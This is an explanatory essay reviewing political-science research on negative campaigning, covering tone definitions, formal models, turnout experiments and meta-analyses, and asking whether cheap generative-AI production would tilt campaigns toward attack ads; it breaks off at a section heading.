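# Would cheap AI persuasion tools push election campaigns toward negative attacks?

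## What an attack ad is and when a campaign gains by running one

A candidate can gain on a rival by raising their own reputation or by lowering the rival's. Political scientists call the second approach negative campaigning, and its most familiar form in the United States is the television attack ad. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, voices and video from written instructions, has made such messages cheaper to make. A campaign can now create them in minutes, vary them for different audiences, and show a real politician in a scene that never took place. Whether this pushes campaigns toward attacks depends on their incentives.

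The software that fabricates an embarrassing scene for an opponent can also dub a candidate's speech into another language or draft their biography. Some press coverage still suggests that AI pushes campaigns toward attacks. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) described AI as almost exclusively a tool of attack ads. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there, including fact-checkers, political consultants and influencers. The fact-checkers and journalists had mostly expected hostile fakes, but many of the AI portrayals that appeared flattered the candidate. In the United States, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber's *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used detection software on the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates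 from 2023 to 2025. The software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated. The study did not sort this material by tone, but the website text came from home pages, biographies and policy pages, where one would not expect attacks.

A campaign's tone is its mix of praise and attack. AI makes both cheaper, so it changes the tone only if it shifts the balance between them. If every campaign ran twice as many ads of every kind, voters would see twice as many attacks, but the tone would not change. Erika Franklin Fowler, a political scientist who tracks American campaign advertising, told Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, that more ads on the air may make a season feel more negative while the proportion of pure attacks stays about the same.

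### How researchers sort ads by tone

A common definition of negative campaigning, from the political scientist John Geer, is "any criticism levelled by one candidate against another during a campaign". A finer division is more useful for single ads. An attack ad mainly criticises an opponent, a promotional ad is only about the candidate it supports, and a contrast ad both criticises the opponent and promotes the candidate.

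The standard American data come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that Fowler co-directs. Coders using its codebook for the 2022 elections, Fowler, Franz and colleagues (2025), *Political Advertising in 2022*, watch each ad and judge whether its primary purpose is to promote a candidate, attack one or contrast them. For contrast ads, they also record whether the ad ends with praise or an attack. In a test set of 1,550 ads, coders agreed on the tone 89.9% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.762, which is decent for a judgment of this kind. The same coders agreed only 69% of the time on whether an ad was mainly about personal characteristics or policy.

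The share of ads counted as negative can more than double depending on the definition. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published counts of broadcast ads in US federal races from September 1, 2024 to Election Day. Of the airings that candidates alone paid for, 29% were attacks, 37% were contrast ads and 34% were promotional. Counting only attacks, 29% of candidates' advertising was negative, but Geer's definition includes contrast ads, which raises the share to 66%. The difference between sponsors is even larger. In the category that covers outside groups, which buy election ads independently of the candidates, 71% of airings were attacks and only 8% were promotional. The mix also varies by medium. Promotional ads made up 53.6% of the 2024 presidential ads on Meta's platforms, 28.2% on Google's and 17.9% on television (Wesleyan Media Project, 2025). A campaign that moved its money from television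 to Facebook could therefore appear less negative mostly because it was running more ads asking supporters for donations.

Countries outside the United States usually have no such archive, so researchers either ask experts to rate a whole campaign, which is cheap but hard to check, or code messages by hand, which is slow. In *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models*, Hartman and Törnberg (2025) found that a language model's coding closely matched that of native speakers in ten languages, then used the model to code 18 million tweets by parliamentarians in 19 European countries. The two hand-coded benchmarks in their study used different definitions of an attack, one much stricter than the other, and because definitions vary like this, percentages from different studies are rarely directly comparable.

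### Negative is not the same as false or rude

These categories don't depend on whether an ad is true. An ad that accurately quotes an opponent's voting record is still an attack ad, and one that invents a war record for its own candidate is still promotional. In *Why We Need to Pay Attention (Again) to Negative Campaigning*, Nai thinks attacks probably harm democracies overall, but accepts that attacks exposing corruption or abuse of power are legitimate and better than keeping quiet.

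Scholars disagree about whether incivility, the breach of ordinary norms of politeness, is a variety of attack or an independent trait of a message. A broader term, "dirty campaigning", also covers disinformation and other deceitful techniques. Nai also points out that the usual definitions cover whether a message contains an attack but not how harsh the attack is. This gap matters for the question about AI because campaigns could use the tools to make their attacks harsher without making more of them, and the tone figures would not change.

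Daepp and colleagues separate tone from deception by classifying AI portrayals of candidates by whether they praise or denigrate the candidate and whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden. They call praise with obvious AI a "soft fake", such as a prime minister's face on a dancing rapper. Praise with hidden AI is an "auth fake", such as a candidate's own speech dubbed with their permission. Open mockery is a "deep roast", and "deepfake" is reserved for portrayals that are both hostile and disguised. Most people use "deepfake" more loosely, for any realistic AI-made video, image or audio of a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. That looser sense suits a discussion of ads and laws better, and under it a deepfake can be flattering or carry a label.

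### The campaign's choice

Suppose a campaign has a fixed budget and wants as many votes as it can get from it. A promotional ad wins some number of votes, *G*. An attack costs its target some number, *L*, but not all of that is gain. Some voters dislike the attack and desert the attacker; this is backlash, *B*. Where a third candidate is running, some of the target's former supporters may go there instead, and this spillover, *S*, also has to come off. The attack is the better buy when

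(*L* − *B* − *S*) ÷ cost of the attack ad > *G* ÷ cost of the promotional ad

where each cost includes both production and delivery: the filming and editing, and then the airtime, postage or paid placement that puts the message in front of voters.

The inequality is simplified. It treats ten airings as ten times as good as one, although returns diminish, and it counts the whole spillover as a loss to the attacker, even if the third candidate has no chance of winning. An attack can also help without moving votes to another candidate, since a supporter of the opponent who stays home narrows the gap by one vote, just as an undecided voter won over by a promotional ad does. Still, the inequality shows that a campaign should ask whether attacks work better than praise for the same money, after subtracting the damage to itself, rather than just whether they work.

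### Who attacks whom

The classic formal treatment is *Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995). In its model, voters initially support one candidate, support the other, or are undecided. Positive campaigning attracts undecided voters, who divide according to how much of it each side does, with diminishing returns. Negative campaigning makes some of the opponent's supporters undecided and, through backlash, some of the attacker's own, but it does not win anyone over directly. Each candidate picks the mix of positive and negative campaigning that yields the most net votes.

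The main result for a two-candidate race is that the front-runner campaigns more positively and attacks less than the opponent. Suppose the leader has 45% of voters and the trailing candidate has 35%, and any attack drives away 4% of the target's supporters and 2% of the attacker's own. When the trailing candidate attacks, the leader loses 1.8 points and the attacker loses 0.7, a net gain of 1.1 for the attacker. When the leader attacks, the net gain is only 0.5, because the trailing candidate has fewer supporters to lose and drops 1.4 points, while the leader has more and drops 0.9.

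In the model's three-candidate races, no candidate attacks the weaker of their two opponents, so every attack either comes from the front-runner or targets them. A candidate who trails far behind and acts mainly as a spoiler does not attack at all.

Other models reach similar conclusions in different ways. In *A Spatial Theory of Positive and Negative Campaigning* (Harrington and Hess, 1996), the candidate whom voters see as having the less attractive personal qualities runs the more negative campaign. *Going Negative in Comparative Perspective* describes a 1998 test in which Theilmann and Wilhite asked political consultants to choose a strategy for hypothetical races. As Skaperdas and Grofman predicted, the consultants went negative when behind and positive when ahead. The test shows that professionals share the intuitions behind the model, but it doesn't show that acting on them wins elections.

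Skaperdas and Grofman's result concerns how candidates divide their effort. *Electoral Campaign Attacks* (Nakaguma and Souza, 2022) includes an explicit cost of attacking, *c*, so it is a more direct guide to what happens when that cost falls. In the model, each candidate decides whether to attack. An attack moves a fixed fraction of the target's support to the attacker, and its cost is measured in the same units as the chance of winning. The trailing candidate always has more to gain from attacking. So when *c* is high nobody attacks, when it falls into a middle range only the trailing candidate does, and when it falls further both do. For example, suppose the candidates have strengths of 2 and 1 on the model's scale and an attack takes a fifth of the target's support (the numbers are invented, but the formula is the paper's). Attacking then raises the trailing candidate's chance of winning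 by 18 percentage points, while hitting back raises the chance of a leader already under attack by just under 10. At any cost between those two values, only the trailing candidate attacks.

This model does not settle whether AI would make campaigns more negative, because its candidates have no promotional ad to buy instead of an attack. They can only attack or do nothing, so if AI lowers *c*, attacks can only increase, spreading from challengers to everyone. Nakaguma and Souza also count the expense of the resulting litigation as part of *c*, and AI does not obviously make lawsuits cheaper.

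When a third candidate is in the race, an attack can also help the rival who didn't make it (spillover). Nakaguma and Souza assume that an attack benefits both of the target's rivals equally, and so predict that the top two hold back from attacking each other when the third is strong. They tested their predictions on 10,461 Brazilian municipal races from 2012 and 2016, using "right of reply" lawsuits, in which a candidate who alleges slander or falsehood asks a judge for the right to respond at the offender's expense. In races decided in a single round, second-placed candidates were the most aggressive, front-runners drew the most attacks, and the top two attacked each other less when the third candidate was stronger. Where the law provided for a runoff, third-placed candidates were markedly more aggressive, since finishing second could now get them into the second round. The lawsuits give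 an unusually clear record of who attacked whom, but they leave out attacks that were fair or that the victim let pass, so the study is about mudslinging more than negative campaigning in general.

Hartman and Törnberg found a related pattern in Europe, where parties in government attacked less than parties outside it. They attribute this to reputation, since a party that hopes to govern in coalition has more to lose by insulting possible partners. In the United States, Gueorguieva and colleagues estimated that incumbents used AI about 20% less than challengers, a gap of only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. AI tools may be going to the candidates with the strongest motive to attack, but challengers short of staff also have reasons to use AI for other work, such as writing a website.

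### What cheaper production changes

Suppose a campaign is buying television time, and delivery costs $180,000 whichever ad it runs. A promotional ad costs $20,000 to make, and an attack that needs footage of the opponent costs $40,000. If AI cuts each production cost to $2,000, the total falls from $200,000 to $182,000 (9%) for the promotional ad and from $220,000 to $182,000 (17%) for the attack. The last column below gives the net votes an attack must yield, for each vote a promotional ad would win, to be worth its price.

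| | Promotional ad, total cost | Attack ad, total cost | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, before AI | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.10 |
| Television, with AI | $182,000 | $182,000 | 1.00 |
| Free posting, before AI | $20,000 | $40,000 | 2.00 |
| Free posting, with AI | $2,000 | $2,000 | 1.00 |

On television the effect is small. AI gives a campaign a new reason to attack only if its attacks are between 1.00 and 1.10 times as productive as its praise. Above that range, the campaign was already attacking before AI arrived, and below it, the campaign still has no reason to start. The range is far wider on social media when posting is free, because production is then the whole cost. There, the point at which attacking becomes worthwhile falls from twice the productivity of praise to equal productivity. If cheap production alone changes tone, the change should appear first in unpaid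 posts and last in television advertising.

However, posting for free does not guarantee an audience. A campaign also needs people to share its message, and attacks may have an advantage there. Nai cites a study of the 2019 European elections in which almost one in five of the parties' Facebook posts contained an attack, and those posts drew considerably more engagement than positive ones.

The example also assumes that attack ads cost more to make than promotional ads, but often they don't. A grainy photograph and an ominous voiceover are cheap, while a promotional ad may need a film crew and a day of the candidate's time. If the two production costs are swapped, the effect reverses. Before AI, a television attack ad is worth running if it wins 0.91 votes for each vote a promotional ad would win. With AI, it needs to win 1.00, so AI pushes the campaign slightly toward promotional ads. The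 case for a tilt toward attack is strongest for ads that show the opponent doing something that was never filmed, which used to require an actor or an animator.

Suppose the promotional ad wins 1,000 votes, while the attack ad reduces the target's vote by 1,500, reduces the attacker's own by 300 through backlash, and adds 150 to a third candidate's. The attack's net gain is 1,050 votes. At the old television prices, it needed a net gain of 1,100 to be worth choosing over the promotional ad, so the campaign stayed positive. AI can lead this campaign to attack in three ways.

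One is the route already described, a lower relative cost of attack. At the new prices 1,050 votes beats 1,000.

A larger persuasion effect could also make attacks worthwhile. If realistic video or a message tailored to the individual voter (microtargeting) raised the target's loss from 1,500 to 1,600, the net gain would be 1,150 and the attack would be worth running even at the old prices. But the same techniques can improve positive ads, so they would change a campaign's tone only if they helped one kind of ad more than the other. Josh Bramlett, an advertising researcher quoted by Rahmanan, describes campaigns producing dozens of digital variations and testing which get the most engagement, a method that works for both kinds. In older research, *The Effects of Negative Political Advertisements* (Lau, Sigelman and colleagues, 1999) concluded that negative ads were no more effective than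 positive ones.

The last way AI could favor attacks is by reducing backlash. If backlash fell from 300 votes to 150, the net gain would rise to 1,200, again enough without any saving on production. Daepp and colleagues found Indian creators trying to limit backlash. One consultant made an image of a candidate cartoonish so that viewers would know it was AI, and maintained that the message still got through. Others added watermarks because they feared defamation charges or losing a following built up over years. The cartoonish image was flattering, but the same reasoning applies to mockery. Anonymous accounts have little reputation to lose and can skip such precautions. AI could just as well increase backlash if voters resent a fabricated scene more than an ordinary insult, so experiments are needed to determine whether it raises or lowers backlash.

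### Reading the size of an effect

Experiments on political messages usually assign people at random to see a message or not, then compare the two groups. The average difference is the persuasion effect, which researchers give in percentage points when the outcome is a vote. Alexander Coppock, a political scientist who runs such experiments, told Rahmanan that a single ad shifts vote choice by 0.7 or 0.8 points on average, measured right after viewing. That means seven or eight extra votes per thousand viewers. The candidate's lead grows by the same number if those voters were undecided, and by twice as many if they switched from the opponent.

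Studies that use ratings, such as how warmly people feel toward a candidate from 0 to 100, often report results in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average answer. If it is 25 points on that scale, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points of warmth. For a vote that splits evenly between two candidates, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be 5 points, which is enormous for campaign advertising. Coppock's 0.8 points would be 0.016 standard deviations. An effect that looks tiny in standard deviations can therefore be large, and a shift in warmth may not change anyone's vote.

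An ad's effect in percentage points can also be converted into a cost per persuaded voter. If the $200,000 promotional ad reaches 250,000 voters (another invented figure) and moves 0.8% of them, it persuades 2,000 people at $100 each. Cheaper production lowers that cost to $91. An ad that moved 0.88% of viewers would lower it by almost as much without any AI saving. A simple experiment on vote choice would need millions of participants to detect the difference between 0.8% and 0.88%.

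## The 1994 turnout experiments and the dispute they began

If attack ads reliably kept an opponent's supporters at home, they could be worth running even if they changed no minds. Political scientists call it demobilization when campaign messages lower turnout. *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?* (Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues, 1994) is the best-known evidence that attack ads do this. It found that exposure to negative ads cut intentions to vote by 5 percentage points. That is a very large effect for one ad, since Coppock estimates that a single ad shifts vote choice by less than one point.

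### Same footage, different tone

Real campaign ads usually differ in subject, pictures and music as well as tone, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of negativity. Ansolabehere and colleagues therefore made versions of an ad that shared the same footage and differed only in tone. They placed an ad inside a recording of an ordinary local newscast, showed it to volunteers who did not know the study's purpose, and asked them afterwards whether they intended to vote. McElroy (1996), in the student newspaper report *Negative ads turns voters away from polls, study says*, writes that the newscast ran for 15 minutes and that more than 3,000 Southern Californians took part over four years. That count covers the whole research program, and the 1994 article was only one part of it.

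*"Targeted" Advertising and Voter Turnout* (Clinton and Lapinski, 2004) points out that the same experiments found that positive ads raised intentions to vote. The 5-point gap between the two versions therefore combines the drop caused by the attack ad with the rise caused by the positive one. Compared with seeing no political ad, seeing the attack ad would have lowered intentions to vote by less than 5 points.

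In *Going Negative*, Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1996) tested whether the pattern held outside the laboratory by classifying the 34 US Senate races of 1992 by overall tone. Turnout averaged 57% of the voting-age population in positive races, 52.4% in mixed ones and 49.7% in negative ones. After they adjusted for other factors, turnout was still 4.5 points higher in positive races than in negative ones. In negative races, 6% of people who voted for president left the Senate line blank, compared with 3.3% in positive races.

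They offered three explanations. An attack may discourage the target's supporters, who find it easier not to vote than to switch sides. It may turn voters against both candidates, so that the attacker loses supporters too. Or it may weaken the sense that voting is a duty and that elections are legitimate. The experiments gave some support to the third explanation, since people who watched negative ads became more cynical about whether public officials respond to citizens. But only the first would make demobilization useful to an attacker, who gains nothing if both sides lose voters equally.

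### The trouble with asking people what they remember

Wattenberg and Brians thought the laboratory result would not hold among real voters. In *Negative Campaign Advertising* (Wattenberg and Brians, 1996), a draft of the article they published three years later, they used the 1992 National Election Study, a large academic survey that had asked people which presidential ads they remembered. Among respondents who complained of too much negative advertising, 82% reported voting, compared with 76% of those who did not. Of the 15% who recalled a specific attack ad, 84% reported voting. The gap was wider among people with weak ties to politics. Respondents without a high school degree were 16 points more likely to have voted if they mentioned negative ads. After Wattenberg and Brians controlled for education, interest in the campaign and news consumption, the association remained, with borderline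 statistical significance.

These figures contradict the idea that attack ads keep a disgusted public at home, but they are poor evidence that attack ads increase turnout. People who follow politics are more likely both to remember ads and to vote. Suppose ads have no effect, and an electorate consists of 1,000 keen citizens, of whom 90% vote and 40% remember an attack ad, and 1,000 indifferent ones, of whom 60% vote and 10% remember one. Turnout will be 84% among those who remember an ad and 72% among those who don't, a 12-point gap that the ads did not cause. Statistical controls reduce this problem only to the extent that the survey measures political interest accurately. Many people who saw the ads will also have forgotten them and be counted as unexposed, which blurs any real difference between the two groups.

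The original researchers made both objections in their reply, *Replicating Experiments Using Aggregate and Survey Data* (Ansolabehere, Iyengar and Simon, 1999). They then reanalyzed the same survey with instrumental variables. This method uses only the differences in ad exposure that come from factors, called instruments, with no other connection to whether a person votes. By this estimate, negative ads lowered turnout, the opposite of what the earlier analysis of the survey had found. Which result is right depends on whether the instruments really had no other link to voting, and the data cannot fully confirm that. Wattenberg and Brians had meanwhile softened their claim. Their draft described a turnout advantage among people who recalled negative ads, while the published version of *Negative Campaign Advertising* reports "no evidence of a turnout disadvantage".

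For a 1999 article on Virginia's 1997 election for governor, Paul Freedman and Ken Goldstein measured exposure to ads without relying on people's memory of them. They combined records of when each ad aired with survey respondents' accounts of which programs they watched. People whose viewing habits exposed them to more negative ads were more likely to vote. This measure is better than recall, but campaigns still decide where and when their ads run. Ashworth and Clinton (2006) warn that it is premature to read such correlations between advertising and turnout as cause and effect. If campaigns buy time where they expect people to vote, heavy advertising and high turnout will go together even if the ads don't affect turnout.

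The Senate figures had more serious problems. Wattenberg and Brians compared them with the official returns and found discrepancies in state after state. In Ohio, where the race was negative, the original dataset showed 9.4% of presidential voters skipping the Senate contest, while the official returns showed 2.8%, apparently because the dataset left out votes for minor Senate candidates. For Alaska, it was missing some 58,000 presidential votes. The gaps were partly due to a decision to exclude absentee ballots, which neither the article nor the book had mentioned, but that could not explain all of them. With the complete returns, the share of voters who skipped the Senate race was virtually the same in positive and negative states. Turnout was still higher in the positive states, but several of them, such as North Dakota and Wisconsin, had no voter registration or allowed it on election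 day, and many of the negative states were in the South, where turnout was low. Once Wattenberg and Brians accounted for these differences, the relationship between campaign tone and turnout was no longer statistically significant.

Ansolabehere, Iyengar and Simon replied that a more careful analysis of the 1992 races confirmed their original finding. Thirty-four races, in states that differ in many other ways, are probably too few to settle the dispute. A non-significant result from a sample that small doesn't rule out an effect of several points, and a significant one can depend on which controls the analyst picks.

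### Criticism and mudslinging

Both camps treated all negativity alike. In *Do Negative Campaigns Mobilize or Suppress Turnout?*, Kahn and Kenney (1999) suspected that voters find relevant criticism useful but are put off by abuse, so the two effects might cancel out in studies that combine them. They examined 30 Senate races from 1990, coding 183 television ads and 2,400 newspaper articles for criticism of the candidates. To identify mudslinging without relying on their own taste, they asked campaign managers to name the main themes of the opponent's campaign and of the press coverage. Most managers named issues, but some described smears, deception or relentless attacks. Kahn and Kenney used these answers to give each race a mudslinging score from 0 to 4.

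The 2,256 survey respondents were more likely to report voting where a larger share of the ads and news coverage was critical, and less likely where there was more mudslinging. Read as ordinary logit coefficients, the estimates imply that, for someone with an even chance of voting, moving from the bottom to the top of the mudslinging scale lowers that chance by about 7 percentage points. Moving from the least to the most critical news coverage in the sample raises it by about the same amount.

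Kahn and Kenney also concluded that tone matters mainly to independents and to people with little interest in or knowledge of politics, but their evidence for this is weaker. The mudslinging coefficient was −0.08 for people with low interest and −0.10 for people with high interest, so the estimated effect was no smaller among the more interested. The high-interest estimate was not statistically significant because that group was half the size, which made the estimate less precise. The difference between independents (−0.11) and partisans (−0.06) is also well within the margin of error.

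The main distinction is more promising, although the evidence for it comes from one election year and from what rival campaign managers said about each other. If it is right, nastier campaigns could lower turnout even if the share of attack ads did not change.

### Bigger samples and real campaigns

Clinton and Lapinski ran the first large experimental follow-up during the 2000 presidential race. More than 10,200 eligible voters, from a panel recruited by random telephone dialing, took the survey at home through a television set connected to the internet. The study used real ads from the Bush and Gore campaigns and their parties. In the first wave, some people saw an attack on Bush, some saw a positive Gore ad and some saw both. In the second, a week before the election, some saw a Gore attack followed by a positive Bush ad, and others saw the two candidates attack each other.

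Neither wave showed attack ads discouraging people from voting. In the first wave, after adjustment for differences between the groups, the attack ad and the positive ad each made people slightly more likely to say they were certain to vote, by almost exactly the same amount. In the second wave, seeing two attacks raised the stated likelihood of voting by 0.2 on a ten-point scale. Independents reacted no differently from partisans. In a follow-up after the election, people who had seen only attacks were no more or less likely to report having voted than people who had seen nothing.

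The study is a less direct replication than its size suggests. Because of a technical fault, 4,614 of the 6,663 people in the first wave never received the videos and became the control group, so only about 2,000 watched an ad. The positive and negative ads differed in content as well as tone, a problem the 1994 design had solved. One or two ads are also very little exposure in a presidential campaign, and Clinton and Lapinski thought it unlikely that the effect of so little extra information would last until election day.

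Field experiments come closer to what a campaign does, because they test messages on voters during a live race and use official records to see who voted. David Niven mailed attacks to randomly chosen voters in a 2003 mayoral election and reported in 2006 that turnout went up among the recipients. Arceneaux and Nickerson randomly varied whether voters heard a positive or a negative version of a campaign's message and reported in 2010 that the tone made no clear difference to turnout.

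The 1999 review by Lau and colleagues found no reliable evidence in 19 tests that attacks lower turnout. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) updated that review with 57 tests. Some showed attacks lowering turnout, some showed them raising it, and most showed an effect close to zero. After corrections for sample size and measurement error, the average effect was −0.02 standard deviations on intended turnout and +0.03 on actual turnout. If about half of people vote, those figures correspond to a fall of 1 percentage point and a rise of 1.5 points. The 1994 estimate would be −0.10 on the same scale, far outside the margin of error of either average.

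Whether a study used real or invented candidates may explain part of the gap between laboratory and field results. In the uncorrected figures, studies with invented candidates tended to find that attacks lowered turnout, while those with real candidates more often found that attacks raised it. This difference cannot fully explain the results of the 1994 experiments, because many of them dealt with actual California races.

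One part of the original account held up better. Across 21 findings, negative campaigning reduced people's sense that they can influence politics by 0.04 standard deviations, and across 11 findings it reduced trust in government by 0.07. These effects are small but consistent. However, evidence that this cynicism keeps people from voting is missing. Wattenberg and Brians had cited earlier research in which political cynicism had no significant independent effect on whether people vote, and the 2007 averages fit that result.

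Ansolabehere and Iyengar expected independents to be the most easily put off by attacks. The review found weak evidence that attacks discourage independents and stir partisans to vote, but it came from only nine studies and fell short of conventional statistical significance. Clinton and Lapinski saw no such pattern in their much larger sample, so the idea remains unproven.

### Could a campaign keep the other side at home?

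An attack could help the attacker even if its average effect on turnout is near zero. If it kept 1% of the target's supporters at home and brought out an equal number of the attacker's, total turnout would not change, but the attacker would still gain. Ansolabehere and Iyengar believed that strategists knew this and that attack ads "can be and are used strategically for demobilization".

Wattenberg and Brians doubted that suppressing turnout would be rational. In their example, 53 million people plan to vote Democratic and 47 million Republican. The Republicans would have to keep more than 6 million Democrats at home to win by suppression alone, but to convert only a little over 3 million. Wattenberg and Brians thought conversion would also be easier, because most voters vote out of habit. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on which voters an ad reaches. Converting a voter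 shifts the margin by two votes and keeping one at home shifts it by one, so suppression is the better strategy wherever it is more than twice as easy. That might well be true of loyal partisans, who would sooner skip an election than vote for the other party.

Timing may matter too. In 2011 the political scientist Yanna Krupnikov argued that an attack makes people less likely to vote only if it targets a candidate they have already chosen. Before people choose, criticism helps them decide, and having a favorite gives them a reason to vote. Afterwards they have little use for it, and it can persuade them that their favorite isn't worth voting for. This would explain why so many studies find no effect on turnout, since most don't separate early attacks from late ones, or attacks on a voter's own candidate from attacks on the opponent.

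Data from actual campaigns suggest that advertising changes who votes. American television stations serve fixed groups of counties, called media markets, and campaigns buy airtime market by market, so neighbors on either side of a market border can see very different numbers of ads. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, used these borders to study the presidential elections from 2004 to 2012. The total volume of advertising had almost no effect on turnout, but a one-standard-deviation increase in a candidate's advertising advantage widened that candidate's margin by about 0.5 points, apparently by changing the partisan make-up of the electorate.

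Spenkuch's interpretation, given in Kellogg Insight's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, is that ads get a candidate's supporters "off the couch". But if that were all they did, turnout should be somewhat higher in heavily advertised places. Either the increase was too small to detect, or some of the other side's supporters stayed home. The study can't show whether attacks were responsible, because it counted ads of every tone together.

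Gordon, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling the Effects of Ad Tone on Voter Turnout and Candidate Choice*, separated the effects of positive and negative ads, using presidential ads from the 2000 and 2004 elections. Positive ads raised turnout, while negative ads were better at shifting the candidates' relative shares of the vote. This offers a less troubling explanation for the 1994 result. A state full of negative ads could have lower turnout than a state full of positive ones because it lacks the boost from positive ads, even if the negative ads drive nobody away. The finding also gives candidates a reason to run positive ads where they have many supporters and negative ads elsewhere.

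A campaign that wanted to suppress the other side's vote would therefore do best to wait until people had made up their minds and then show the attack only to the opponent's supporters. Microtargeted messages suit this better than broadcast television ads, which also reach undecided voters and the attacker's own side. Even so, Spenkuch and Toniatti measured a shift of only half a point from a large advantage in presidential advertising. That shift includes all the ads' effects on the two candidates' votes, so any contribution from suppression was probably even smaller.

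## Whether attack ads persuade: the 2007 review of 111 studies and later trials

Attack ads do little to keep an opponent's supporters at home, so if they are worth buying, it must mostly be because they change how people vote. The 2007 review by Lau and colleagues, which found almost no effect on turnout, also found that across 43 tests, negative campaigning won no more votes than the alternatives. Large experiments since then suggest that attacks and praise both persuade a little, and that which persuades more varies by election.

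### How the review combined 111 studies

The 1999 version of the review used 123 findings from 52 studies. By mid-2006 the literature had grown to 294 findings from 111 studies, and the newer work on real campaigns was more rigorous. Lau and colleagues also wrote to about 275 scholars to ask for unpublished papers, because researchers often don't publish results that show no effect, and a review of published work alone would then exaggerate the effects of attacks. The review included only studies that compared a negative message or campaign with a positive, neutral or less negative one. It therefore measures whether attacks work better than the alternatives, which is close to the choice a campaign faces.

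The studies measured outcomes ranging from how much people liked a candidate to official vote totals. To put them on one scale, the reviewers converted each finding into *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Many of the studies used regression instead of a simple comparison of two groups, so the reviewers calculated *d* for these as 2*t*/√*df*, where *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error and *df* is roughly the number of cases. For example, a regression on 400 people with a *t* of 2 would have a *d* of 0.2.

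They then weighted each finding by its sample size, which made a big difference. In one study, 24 people watched ads from Senate races in another state, and the attacks hurt the target by 0.46 standard deviations. Another surveyed 6,110 people during real Senate campaigns and found an effect of about 0.05. The simple average of the two is about 0.26, but the weighted average is 0.05. Finally, the reviewers scaled the effects up slightly, because imprecise survey questions make real differences look smaller. Most studies did not report how reliable their questions were, so the reviewers often had to assume a value.

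### Attacks hurt both candidates

The table gives the review's main averages in standard deviations. Positive numbers are results in the attacker's favor, so the 0.14 in the second row means people liked the target less.

| Outcome | Findings | Simple average | After corrections | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the ad | 21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | ±0.24 |
| Feeling toward the target | 31 | 0.29 | 0.14 | ±0.14 |
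| Feeling toward the attacker | 40 | −0.37 | −0.21 | ±0.16 |
| Attacker's standing relative to the target | 10 | −0.28 | −0.13 | ±0.53 |
| Intended vote | 27 | −0.03 | −0.02 | ±0.16 |
| Actual vote | 16 | −0.14 | −0.04 | ±0.06 |

People remember attack ads better than positive ones and learn slightly more about the campaign from them. They think less of the target afterwards, but they also think less of the attacker. The average drop is larger for the attacker, but the two averages come largely from different studies, and the gap between them is well within the margin of error. Only ten findings compared both candidates directly, and they varied too much to show which one loses more. Lau and colleagues therefore declined to conclude that attacks do more harm to the attacker. The Polarization Research Lab, an academic group, is less cautious in its summary of the literature. It tells candidates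 that an attack will generally lose them at least as much support as it takes from the target, but the averages are too imprecise to support that claim.

Only 12 of the 43 findings on votes favored the attacker, and most were close to zero. Lau and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from 18 findings in their 1999 review. They had also tested and rejected 11 ideas about special circumstances in which attacks might work.

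The review's finding of no average effect is good evidence against attacks being far more powerful than praise, but the review could not have detected an advantage of the size that campaigns compete over. Its margin of error on the intended vote was 0.16 standard deviations, or about 8 percentage points in an evenly split electorate, while a single ad usually shifts the vote by less than one point.

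The review found small declines in trust in government and in people's sense that they can influence politics, and these declines were larger among people who saw more attack ads. Some of the underlying studies asked people how negative they thought a campaign was, and cynical people may notice more negativity. Experiments avoid this problem. In one by Deborah Brooks and John Geer, civil criticism lowered trust by 0.11 standard deviations and uncivil criticism by 0.05, so rudeness did not seem to be the cause. The Polarization Research Lab cites later work that also finds a loss of trust.

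### Weaknesses in the averages

The largest effects came from the smallest studies. Weighting by sample size cut the estimated harm to the target from 0.29 to 0.11, and the backlash from 0.37 to 0.16. The last correction then raised both a little. This pattern would be expected if small studies are more likely to circulate when they find large effects. Writing to 275 scholars reduces this bias but can't remove it, since some will have forgotten or abandoned their null results.

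Artificial settings probably also make both the damage to the target and the backlash against the attacker look much larger than they would be in a real race. In one experiment, 451 prospective jurors read about two invented candidates, and attacks lowered ratings of the target by 1.40 standard deviations and of the attacker by 1.52. When Arceneaux and Nickerson tested messages on real voters during the 2004 election, the corresponding effects were 0.02 and zero. People have no prior knowledge of an invented candidate's record or party history, so a single ad can supply most of what they think.

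Many of the experiments used students, but this may be a smaller problem. Lau and colleagues found no consistent difference between students and the general public. *A Meta-Analysis of Political Advertising* (Benoit, Leshner and Chattopadhyay, 2007) found that students learned more from ads than other people did, but their attitudes toward the candidates changed less. Student samples can therefore raise or lower an average effect, depending on the outcome measured.

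A harder problem with studies of real elections is that campaigns choose when to attack. In Christopher Bratcher's study of Senate races from 1986 to 1998, negative campaigning went with worse results for incumbents and better ones for challengers. Attacks might work only for challengers, or incumbents might attack more when they are behind, as Skaperdas and Grofman's model predicts, and would tend to do badly even without attack ads. A randomized experiment solves this problem, which remains however many races of the same kind are added to the average.

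Benoit and colleagues also pointed out that comparing attacks with praise can't show whether either works, because the difference would be zero whether both were useless or both were equally effective. They therefore pooled only studies that had a control group or measured opinions before and after. In seven such studies with 1,113 participants, political ads of all kinds changed attitudes toward candidates, with an average correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. That is a large effect from a small sample, and much bigger trials have since found far weaker effects.

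### Trials of real ads during real campaigns

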